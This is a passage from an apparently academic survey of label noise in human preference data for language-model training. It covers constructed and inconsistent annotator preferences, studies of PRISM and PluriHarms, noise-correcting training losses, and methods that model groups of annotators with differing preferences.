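People can also contradict themselves in a predictable way. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The first bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the second. Among the people who had chosen the first bet, 87% asked more for the second.

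Random slips would produce contradictions in both directions, but judging from the figures, only about 11% of the people who chose the big prize failed to price it higher. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Two economists repeated the experiment to discredit the finding but confirmed it. Later experimenters eliminated these reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

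Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one, at least for important, complex or unfamiliar options. The article opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, whose view Slovic shares, says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Choices and ratings in preference data can therefore disagree even if annotators are careful. In another study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. People seem to favour the criterion they consider most important when they choose, while filling in a figure makes them weigh one criterion against another. An annotator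 might similarly choose the more accurate of two responses but give the warmer one a higher rating. Each answer could be perfectly repeatable, and it isn't obvious that either method reveals the true preference.

### One preference with errors, or several preferences

Researchers disagree about what varies even when the method stays the same. *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories* (Loomes and Sugden, 1995) compares two existing models of error with a third approach, in which the preference itself varies. It shows that the same theory of choice can yield very different predictions depending on which source of randomness one adds.

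Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate the difference with a student who repeatedly offers a thesis adviser a choice of two meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always picks the nearer place. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. These majority choices form a cycle, like a Condorcet cycle among three voters, with three days in place of three people. If we assume that the adviser has one ranking and sometimes errs, the cycle looks irrational.

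A second adviser looks more sensible, choosing the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. One ranking with some errors could explain this, but no mixture of consistent rankings can. Any ranking that puts the coffee shop above the alumni centre must also put the library above the alumni centre or the coffee shop above the library. Each of those happens 10% of the time, so a mixture could put the coffee shop above the alumni centre at most 20% of the time, but this adviser does so 30% of the time.

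The two accounts imply opposite ways of handling labels. If the first adviser had one ranking, the minority choices would be mistakes that a developer should discard. If the ranking depends on the day, every choice is an accurate report, and the day is hidden context. An annotator with conflicting priorities may likewise care more about frankness on one day and kindness on another. Regenwetter and colleagues find the error account unsatisfying when people choose each option about half the time, because it then requires error rates close to 50%.

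In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) replies that the shares of choices can't show whether someone's preferences are cyclic. Someone whose preferences are cyclic on every occasion, 66 times in one direction and 34 in the other, produces almost the same shares as someone like the first adviser, who is never cyclic. Birnbaum's alternative assumes that preferences stay fixed within one block of questions but may change between blocks. Researchers ask each question twice within a block and use the contradictions to estimate the error rate. This gives developers a workable way to separate slips from changes of preference, if the blocks are short enough that preferences don't change within them.

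When a person's preferences fluctuate and they also make slips, their most frequent answer can differ from the option they usually prefer. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) describes a simulated person choosing between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. Their attitude to risk varies symmetrically around a slightly cautious average, so they prefer the certain $5 on 60% of occasions. They also make random errors, more often when the options are close in value. Together, the two sources of noise lead the person to take the gamble 53% of the time, though neither would produce that majority alone. On the most cautious occasions, the gamble is only slightly worse than the $5, and the person takes it by mistake 34% of the time. On the most adventurous occasions, the gamble is much better, and they mistakenly refuse it only about 5% of the time.

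### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this older research to data for language models. It divides annotators' responses into four types and suggests a different treatment for each.

| Type of response | What produces it | Suggested treatment | Share of 44 contradictions in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
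| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it, using pluralistic methods where people differ | 2% |

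They propose four tests to tell these types apart. Low agreement when an annotator rates the same item at different times suggests non-attitudes. Sensitivity to rewording suggests constructed preferences. Sensitivity to response order suggests careless shortcuts. Incompatible answers to different questions about the same value suggest the annotator has no coherent position. None of these tests can detect annotators who interpret a criterion differently but consistently. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as informative and another always reads it as emotionally supportive, both will pass.

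Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, where people rated chatbots' answers, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), where annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. They used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%). The median annotator's own rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so the contradictions were not confined to a few people.

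Some of these differences are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, so some of the others may reflect a real preference between different answers. In PluriHarms, the pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differed in how harmful they were. For the three they considered equivalent, about 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. The PRISM rate is also uncertain, because a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 55% across 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

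A person's ratings can also change without changing their preference labels. If someone is stricter on Thursday than on Monday and scores every response 20 points lower, all their ratings change but they still prefer the same responses.

The clearest examples are 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different ratings to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a non-attitude because no plausible preference would explain it. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third participant rated a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's question 47 one time and 1 another, probably because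 they had not read it properly when they gave it 47.

PRISM's design offers a more ordinary explanation for some of these cases. After the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model, so the same short reply could appear twice at once. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that rating on a scale adds some noise within each person's ratings, and their slider did not show the number it recorded.

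The classification is weak evidence of how common each type is. It covers only contradictions, and the researchers used the content of a prompt to decide whether a preference was plausible. They classified all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but none of the four involving contested values. This fits poorly with Converse, who found signs of non-attitudes on political questions, where people could plausibly have real preferences. The paper's argument that these problems matter most for value judgements also rests on only four cases.

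### Whether the contradictions cancel out

The most important result for a definition based on self-contradiction is that, in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent answers lean towards "harmless", collecting more labels from the same mix of people would make the average more precise without removing the bias.

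To produce these figures, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied across different prompts within a theme, so the figures do not measure self-contradiction. They divided this variation by the amount expected if they had grouped the same annotator's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across the whole dataset.

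An annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. For example, two annotators might rate five privacy prompts of increasing severity and five harmless prompts. The strict annotator gives every privacy prompt 100 and every harmless prompt 0. The lenient one gives 100 to the two most severe privacy prompts and 0 to everything else. Their average ratings are 50 and 20. For privacy, the strict annotator's ratio is 0 and the lenient annotator's is about 1.7, so the lenient one appears far less consistent. Yet both could repeat every rating exactly, in which case they would differ only in their standards. *PluriHarms* gives some support to this reading. It found that predictions adapted to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be hard to achieve if the ratings were mostly random.

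The changed verdicts are also hard to interpret. They come from simulated panels of five annotators, which can easily reach different majorities on a close prompt. In a more detailed count, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half remained and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, but the paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to 18.6%. It also doesn't report how many verdicts would change after removing a random half, and without that comparison the changes can't be attributed to inconsistency.

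Equivalent prompts provide more direct evidence, because the same people rated both versions. When annotators rated two requests for help finding weaknesses in an app, 22% gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. When they rated two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings more than 30 points apart, including one annotator who gave 100 and 0, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding annotators would not close a 15-point gap that comes from the wording. The two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, though, because one refers to ignoring alarms and the other to maximising power.

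Purely random answers can also shift an average, because on a scale with fixed ends they pull it toward the midpoint. If attentive annotators rate a prompt 90 and a fifth of annotators move the slider at random, the average falls to 82 however many people take part. If attentive annotators rate a prompt 10, the average rises to 18. Random answers make dangerous content look milder and harmless content look worse, although with enough annotators neither average would cross the midpoint.

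### Richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better noise models could account for these patterns. A Bradley–Terry model can include a separate reliability parameter for each annotator, and a hierarchical model can add effects for each item. They reply that the four types of response need different treatment, and that adding parameters to a single noise scale would obscure this. They also argue that a standard noise model is least suited to errors biased in one direction.

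Their point about direction is weaker, since a parameter for each annotator's leniency could account for a general tendency to give low harm ratings. Their point about treatment is more persuasive. Suppose a model correctly estimates that an annotator chooses response A 75% of the time. If the annotator has a weak preference for A, the developer should keep the labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. If the annotator instead chooses A whenever it appears first, the developer should change the task. The developer can't tell which case applies from the 75% alone. A richer model could distinguish them if it also received the order of the responses, which is the same extra data a better test would need.

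Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which is evidence against the objection that careless annotators cause most of it. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the within-theme ratio, and the theme accounted for over four times as much variance as the annotator did. If the ratio does capture unreliable answers, screening out certain people would miss much of the problem.

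Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study does not show whether excluding or down-weighting inconsistent labels would improve one. *PRISM-X* offers indirect evidence about how much lasting individual preference such labels contain. It brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to try models trained on the original ratings. People preferred a model adapted to their own earlier ratings to a generic one, but it did only slightly better than a model trained on everyone's ratings together. Individual preferences may have changed or never been stable, or the training method may have failed to learn them. GPT-4o, playing each participant from their profile, matched their individual judgements far less well than people matched their own, so the participants' answers were not just random.

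Repeating some questions would give developers better evidence at a modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is a small sample for judging individuals. If someone contradicts 18% of their answers, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats would typically be off by eight or nine percentage points.

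## What noise correction does to real disagreement

Developers who never repeat a question can still try to correct their labels for noise. The usual corrections assume, as the gold-reward definition does, that each pair has one correct order, and they try to undo the labels that depart from it. This works well for random mistakes. But in the pair on car-free streets, where 70% of labels favour response A, a correction that takes A as the correct order would treat the other 30% as mistakes even if they are sincere.

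### Majority voting and filtering

Majority voting replaces the labels on a pair with the choice that most annotators made. Suppose a developer draws three annotators at random for each pair where 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. The majority picks A 78% of the time, so a reward model trained on the majority labels learns a preference of 78% instead of 70%. With five annotators per pair it learns 84%, and with 25 it learns 98%. Larger panels would bring the labels closer to the truth if everyone preferred A and 30% of the labels were mistakes, but when 30% of people do prefer B, larger panels remove more of those people's influence on the model.

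Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagree still leaves some contested pairs in the data, because annotators sometimes agree by chance. When 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, three annotators all agree on 37% of pairs, and they choose A in 93% of those cases. Requiring n annotators to agree multiplies the reward gap by n, so with three annotators it rises from 0.85 to 2.54. Dropping every diverging pair would also remove 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. When Ali and colleagues trained only on unanimous ratings, toxicity fell less than with any other method they tested.

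Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, measured how training on majority labels changes a model's predictions on agreed and disputed pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MultiPref and tested it on 200 pairs of each kind. Training with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation, raised accuracy on agreed pairs from 72.5% to 89.5%. On disputed pairs, it moved the model's predicted preference from about 8 percentage points away from an even split to about 40, which means a typical prediction went from 58 to 42 before training to 90 to 10 afterwards.

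Majority voting can't explain all of this, because ordinary direct preference optimisation, trained on the same majority labels, ended only 10 points from an even split, with an accuracy of 79.5%. *FGD-Align* attributes SimPO's overconfidence to its training objective, which has no reference model to limit drift and requires a minimum margin between responses. The measure also favours indecisive models, since one that predicted 50% on every pair would get a perfect score on the disputed pairs.

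The paper's own method replaces the majority label with a strength between 0 and 1. It reached 90% accuracy on agreed pairs and stayed within 8 points of an even split on disputed ones. It still favours majorities. With four annotators and the published settings, the annotator furthest from the consensus gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%. If three annotators strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, a plain average gives A a strength of 0.70, while this method gives it about 0.83.

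### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate e can keep every label and change the penalty instead. Let L(a over b) be the usual penalty for a label that prefers a to b, −ln P(a over b). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

[(1 − e) L(a over b) − e L(b over a)] / (1 − 2e).

The correction subtracts what flipped labels would add on average. Suppose the true label prefers a. With probability 1 − e, the recorded label is correct and the penalty is the expression above. With probability e, the recorded label is flipped, and a and b trade places in the expression. Averaging the two cases cancels the L(b over a) terms and leaves L(a over b) with a weight of [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e), which equals 1. The average penalty is therefore the same as clean labels would give.

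Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error of the trained model grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, that factor is 2.5. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a developer would need about six times as many labels to offset the increase.

Now suppose the developer sets e to 0.3 and nobody has made a mistake. Of the labels on car-free streets, 70% favour A, and each contributes [0.7 L(A over B) − 0.3 L(B over A)] / 0.4. The other 30% favour B, and each contributes the same expression with A and B swapped. The L(B over A) terms again cancel, leaving L(A over B), the same penalty as if every label favoured A. In general, if a share q of the labels favours A, the correction implies a true share of (q − e) / (1 − 2e), which here is (0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 100%. The correction therefore removes the minority's preference,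 and because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%, the fitted gap grows for as long as training continues.

| Treatment of labels that split 70 to 30 | Share for A that the reward model learns | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three annotators | 78% | 1.29 |
| Only pairs on which three annotators agree | 93% | 2.54 |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
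| Corrected loss, e = 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.3 | 100% | No limit |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.3 | 58% | 0.32 |

Label smoothing, shown in the last row, is an older method that adds the term e L(b over a), which the corrected loss subtracts. It makes the model less confident about every pair, so the model still reflects the minority's preference but overestimates how many people hold it.

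If the minority share on a pair is smaller than e, the corrected loss implies a majority share above 100%. At e = 0.2, a 90/10 split becomes a majority share of 117%, and the loss falls without limit as the reward gap between the two responses grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that values of e from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. A developer who applied 0.2 to a whole dataset would erase every minority of up to 20%, including those that reflect real disagreement.

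The mathematics is correct if e is the rate of mistakes, but anonymous labels don't identify that rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows it and say that in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. That value need not be the rate of mistakes. Published noise rates aren't reliable estimates of it either. *PORT* (2026), which proposes another robust training method, states that 20% to 40% of the annotations in common preference datasets contain labelling errors. In Gao and colleagues' work, the same range came from disagreement between sets of labels, so using it as e counts all disagreement as error.

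The correction also assumes that flips are unrelated to the content of the responses. It can still handle annotators who err more often in favour of one position than the other. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that randomising the order of the responses makes this problem equivalent to a single flip rate. Errors that depend on content are harder to correct. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the experimenters flipped labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels, a method that models noise explicitly did worse than direct preference optimisation with no correction. A minority of people who prefer short answers would produce labels with the same pattern.

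### Latent Collective Preference Optimization

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), first called Latent Collective Preference Optimization, estimates the flip rate during training instead of fixing it in advance, along with the chance that each label is correct. It assumes that every pair has a noise-free preference, "the label we would obtain in the absence of annotation errors". Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label matches this preference.

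The method uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden quantities and refitting the model to the guesses:

1. For each label, it takes the model's current probability p for the recorded choice and computes the chance that the label is correct, w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. It trains the language model on the recorded choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w.
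3. It sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, then starts again.

In the first step, a label looks correct if it agrees with the model's current prediction. If mistakes are rare and random, the model's predictions soon reflect the true preferences, and mistaken labels disagree with them.

When annotators form two stable groups that disagree, the "latent collective preference" that the procedure finds is the preference of the larger group. Suppose 70% of annotators belong to one group and 30% to the other, and the two groups choose opposite responses on every pair. The model starts with no preference, and every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9. If the model can fit each pair exactly, the smaller group's estimated reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.65, 0.33 and 0.05 in successive rounds, while the larger group's approaches 1. The second step then trains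 the model on the opposite of what the smaller group chose, although nobody in either group has made a mistake.

Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. To test this, they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and randomly flipped labels in copies of a dataset. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked agreement with GPT-4o, which shows that the method can detect random flips. But a person who consistently disagreed with GPT-4o would also have a low reliability in such a test.

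They had no information about annotators in their main experiments, so they treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. The method improved all four training algorithms they tested, on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, the largest gain was 7.0 percentage points, with the length-adjusted win rate for direct preference optimisation on Mistral rising from 28.5% to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, gains ranged from 0.5 to 5.4 points.

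Cao and colleagues tried four starting guesses for reliability, and the gain in adjusted win rate depended on which one they used. The 7-point gain came from the best of them, 0.9. Starting from 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points, and the Arena-Hard score was no better than without the method. One might expect this sensitivity, since the labels alone don't determine the flip rate. On a single pair with a 70/30 split and one virtual annotator, the procedure estimates A's true share at about 74% if it starts from 0.9 and about 79% if it starts from 0.75.

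### Noise estimates from optimal transport

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate how much of five public datasets is noisy.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

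Cleanlab flagged the samples. This software library looks for labels that contradict a classifier's predictions, so a flag means the label was hard to predict from the text. Nobody asked the annotators again or checked the responses for errors.

The datasets record preferences differently, which could explain much of the difference in their rates. The three with low rates contain ratings of individual responses, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses was preferred, which SHP infers from votes on Reddit comments, but the paper's reward models score one response at a time. The paper lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of pairs in that dataset's training set, which suggests that the classifier was also given each response without the one it was compared with.

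Even perfect labels look noisy when they are predicted from only one of the two responses. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each pair contains two random responses, and every annotator picks the better one. A response of quality 0.6 then wins 60% of its comparisons. The best prediction is that a response won if its quality is above 0.5, which is wrong 25% of the time. When both responses answer the same prompt and are about equally good, the error rate gets closer to 50%. Rates of 39% and 48% could therefore arise with few or no labelling mistakes. Conflicting criteria would also raise these rates, since HH-RLHF combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A low rate shows only that the labels are predictable, and they can be predictable because all annotators share a bias.

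The estimated noise rates determine how much data the method discards. The method converts each prompt and response into an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. It then matches labelled samples with the reward model's predictions. The penalty for a match increases with the distance between the texts and the difference between the label and the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport matches every sample while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. Pan, Yang and colleagues match only a fraction of the samples, equal to one minus the estimated noise rate, and ignore the rest. At the rate estimated for HH-RLHF, their method would leave out 39% of the data.

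Pan, Yang and colleagues assume that similar texts deserve similar scores, so a label that contradicts its neighbours is probably wrong. On the question of car-free streets, the labels that contradict their neighbours are the minority's. If the estimated noise rate were 30%, the optimisation could leave out just those labels. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption could fail when noise follows a systematic pattern, but they have in mind adversarial data, not a minority with different preferences.

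They tested the method on the three datasets with low estimated noise, after flipping some of the training labels. With 20% flipped, the reward model's mean squared error on HelpSteer was 0.063, compared with 0.083 after standard training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two figures were 0.057 and 0.089. None of the 15 other denoising methods they tried had a lower error. A language model trained with the improved rewards also gave slightly more safe answers, according to an AI judge. These are real gains in handling label flips that the experimenters added at random.

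### Benchmark gains and outcomes for groups

The benchmark gains are evidence that correction helps, but we would expect many of them whether correction removed mistakes or real disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 applies one judge's standard to every answer, and the tests on flipped labels count the original label as correct. Suppose a correction turns a 70% preference for A into 100%, and the language model goes from giving A 70% of the time to always giving A. A judge who shares the majority's taste will score the corrected model higher even if every label for B was sincere.

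Treating real disagreement as noise can raise average satisfaction. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a model that gives each answer in proportion to its support gives people the answer they prefer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always gives A does so 70% of the time. But B's supporters go from getting their answer 30% of the time to never getting it. Evaluators need separate results for each group to see this loss, because the overall average improves.

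Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report such results in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They define distortion as the average value a group would get from its best fixed mixture of responses, divided by the value it gets from the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy serves the group as well as that mixture would, and 1.25 means the mixture would give it 25% more value. Their method learns from one comparison per person but also uses group memberships, so it can give different groups different responses. The groups can overlap.

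Their first study used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. For each person in the training data, the researchers simulated one comparison and labeled the coffee that person had rated higher as preferred, breaking ties at random, so the labels contained no mistakes relative to the ratings. The researchers then compared six groups, including groups defined by age, gender and knowledge of coffee.

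| Policy | Worst group's distortion, coffees | Worst group's distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Same algorithm as the first row, without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Compared with picking a coffee at random, both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups. The data contained no noise, so noise correction could not have prevented the losses in those groups.

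The last column comes from a second study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Picking at random was by far the worst policy here, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and almost no persona liked them best. Learning a shared preference is much safer when it mainly means learning to avoid errors.

Brodkey and colleagues also added noise to the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a factor of 4, so that people sometimes chose the option they had rated lower. They note that less label noise does not always improve welfare. In the study of answers, the worst group's distortion under their method was 1.059 with noise and 1.069 without. This difference is tiny and comes from synthetic ratings. With coffees, the same method did slightly better without noise. But the two methods that ignored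 groups did slightly better with noise in both studies. On the answers, for instance, Nash learning went from 1.36 without noise to 1.32 with it.

One possible reason is that some inconsistency carries information about how strong people's preferences are, as in the Pell Grant example. When every choice follows the ratings exactly, that information is lost, and the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove for their method becomes vacuous. Their experiments are too small to show how often this matters in practice, but they don't support the idea that removing inconsistency must make people better off.

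### When correction is justified

Noise correction is easiest to justify for pairs with a checkable answer, such as two solutions to an equation, one with a sign error. Even here, the developer should check the solutions rather than rely on the vote, because majority voting and the corrected loss both depend on most labels being right. If 70% of annotators miss the sign error, the corrected loss with e = 0.3 trains the reward model to give the wrong solution a preference probability of 1.

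Careless annotators are another good case for noise correction, provided that developers don't infer carelessness from disagreement with the majority. They can instead check for it using questions with known answers, implausibly fast responses, or repeated pairs. If these checks show that one annotator in ten clicks at random, half of that annotator's labels will be reversed, so the overall flip rate is 5%. With e = 0.05, the corrected loss changes the 70% preference for A to 72%, and the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.96. This removes the effect of the random clicks and leaves a 28% minority who prefer B. If developers can identify the careless annotators, dropping their labels has the same effect without any formula.

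At flip rates this low, correction may not be worth doing. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that standard training can tolerate random flips when the data fall into compact, well-separated clusters, and recommends examining the data before choosing a robust method. Correction changes the result most when e is large, which is also when a developer most needs independent evidence that the flips are mistakes.

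A developer who corrects anyway can test the effect on each group separately. In the example of city residents and villagers, the developer would train one model with the correction and one without it, then compare how well each predicts new labels from each group. If the correction removed random mistakes, predictions should improve or stay the same for both groups. If they improve for city residents and get worse for villagers, the correction has probably removed some of the villagers' preferences.

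## Definitions of noise that need no single true reward

Noise correction needs a correct order for each pair. A developer can avoid this requirement by judging labels against a different standard: what the same person usually chooses, what similar people prefer, how opinion divides in a population, which responses are acceptable, or what the annotation instructions require.

These standards differ on which of the ten labels on car-free streets are noise. Three annotators chose response B, which keeps current car access. One of them misread response A, one was undecided, and one depends on a car.

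### The person's usual choice

Suppose a developer asks someone to choose between A and B many times, under conditions the developer considers equivalent, and the person chooses A a share p of the time. The labels for whichever option the person chooses less often are noise, so the person's noise rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. To estimate this rate, the developer has to know who gave each label and repeat some questions, as in a consistency test.

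Under this definition, the misreader's label for B is noise if they usually read response A correctly and choose it. The undecided annotator's label is noise if they choose A more often than B. The car-dependent annotator's label is not noise. A person who picks each response half the time has no usual choice, so the definition can't identify which label is noise. Near-even preferences are also hard to measure. If someone chooses A 60% of the time, five repeats will show a majority for B in 32% of cases.

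The definition fails when a mistake recurs, since an annotator who overlooks A's exemptions every time has a noise rate of zero.

The amount of noise also depends on which occasions count as equivalent. Suppose an annotator drives to work on weekdays and walks at weekends, and chooses B on the five weekdays and A on the other two days. Two of the seven labels are noise if all days are equivalent, but none are if weekdays and weekends are different conditions.

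Even under identical conditions, inconsistency can carry information, as in the Pell Grant example. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, give the Bradley–Terry formula a sensitivity β that varies randomly from one comparison to another:

P(a over b) = the average over β of 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b)))).

With a reward gap of 1, someone whose β is 0.85 chooses A 70% of the time, and someone whose β is 3 chooses it 95% of the time. How often a person chooses B then reflects how strong their preference is.

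Imai and colleagues report that their method improved performance by 11.2 points with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. This gain does not test their interpretation of inconsistency, because the method infers the distribution of β from ordinary comparisons and doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice. β is always positive, so changing it can make a preference weaker or stronger but never reverse it. If A has the higher reward, then under the model, the car-dependent annotator's label can only be an unlikely choice by someone who prefers A.

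### The preference of an inferred group

Developers seldom have repeated answers, but they can often group annotators who answer similarly. Let k be an annotator's group and r_k the reward function that best describes that group's preferences. If the annotator prefers B to A, the label is noise if r_k(A) is higher than r_k(B). To use this definition, the developer needs to know which labels came from the same person and have enough of them to place that person in a group.

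Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the idea that each person has an ideal point, which represents the response they would like best. Their model maps responses to points in a space where similar responses lie close together, and people tend to prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal. With the logistic curve, the probability is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(a)² − d(b)²)),

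where d is the distance from the person's ideal point.

Learning a separate ideal point for everyone would take many labels per person. PAL therefore assumes that each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a scale from 0 to 4 measures how much road space a response leaves for cars, with prototypes at 0 and 4, response A at 1 and response B at 3. A person who puts 75% of their weight on the prototype at 0 has an ideal point of 1 and chooses A 98% of the time. A person who puts 45% of their weight there has an ideal point of 2.2 and chooses A 31% of the time. For a new person, the developer has to estimate only the K weights.

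Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels in which a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data and 91.6% of choices by new people after seeing ten labels from each. Ordinary direct preference optimisation, which learns one preference for everyone, predicted 58.9% and 55.4%. The two groups were built into the data, so the test shows that PAL can find such groups but not that real annotators fall into them.

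Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people whose ideal lies outside the range of the prototypes. Suppose someone wants to ban even the vehicles that A exempts and to turn roads into parks. Their ideal is at −2, but the closest PAL can place it is 0. Between a response at −2 and one at 0, they would choose the one at −2, but PAL would predict with 98% probability that they would choose the one at 0, so the choices they feel most strongly about would look like noise.

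*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* takes a stricter approach and puts every user in exactly one group. Users label clips of a robot as good or bad, and the method repeats three steps:

1. For each user and each group, it multiplies together the probabilities that the group's reward model gives to the user's labels.
2. It assigns the user to the group with the highest product, after allowing for any prior assumption about group sizes.
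3. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels. Everyone else's labels get a small weight, which keeps small groups from overfitting.

Suppose a user has given ten labels. If one group's model gives each label a probability of 80% and the other group's model gives each 60%, multiplying the ten probabilities gives about 0.107 for the first group and 0.006 for the second. With equal priors, the probability that the user belongs to the first group is about 95%.

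In tests on 30 simulated users with 50 labels each, the groups matched the users' true preferences better than groups from other methods did. With five groups, the score for group separation was 0.54 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. When labels were scarce, policies trained for groups also tended to satisfy users better than policies trained for individuals. Pooling labels reduces the effect of each user's labeling mistakes, but also of any preference the user does not share with the group.

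### How the number of groups changes the noise rate

Suppose 100 annotators choose between A and B and say whether parking charges should rise or fall, and none of them makes a mistake. Sixty choose A and higher charges, 25 choose B and lower charges, and 15 choose B and higher charges.

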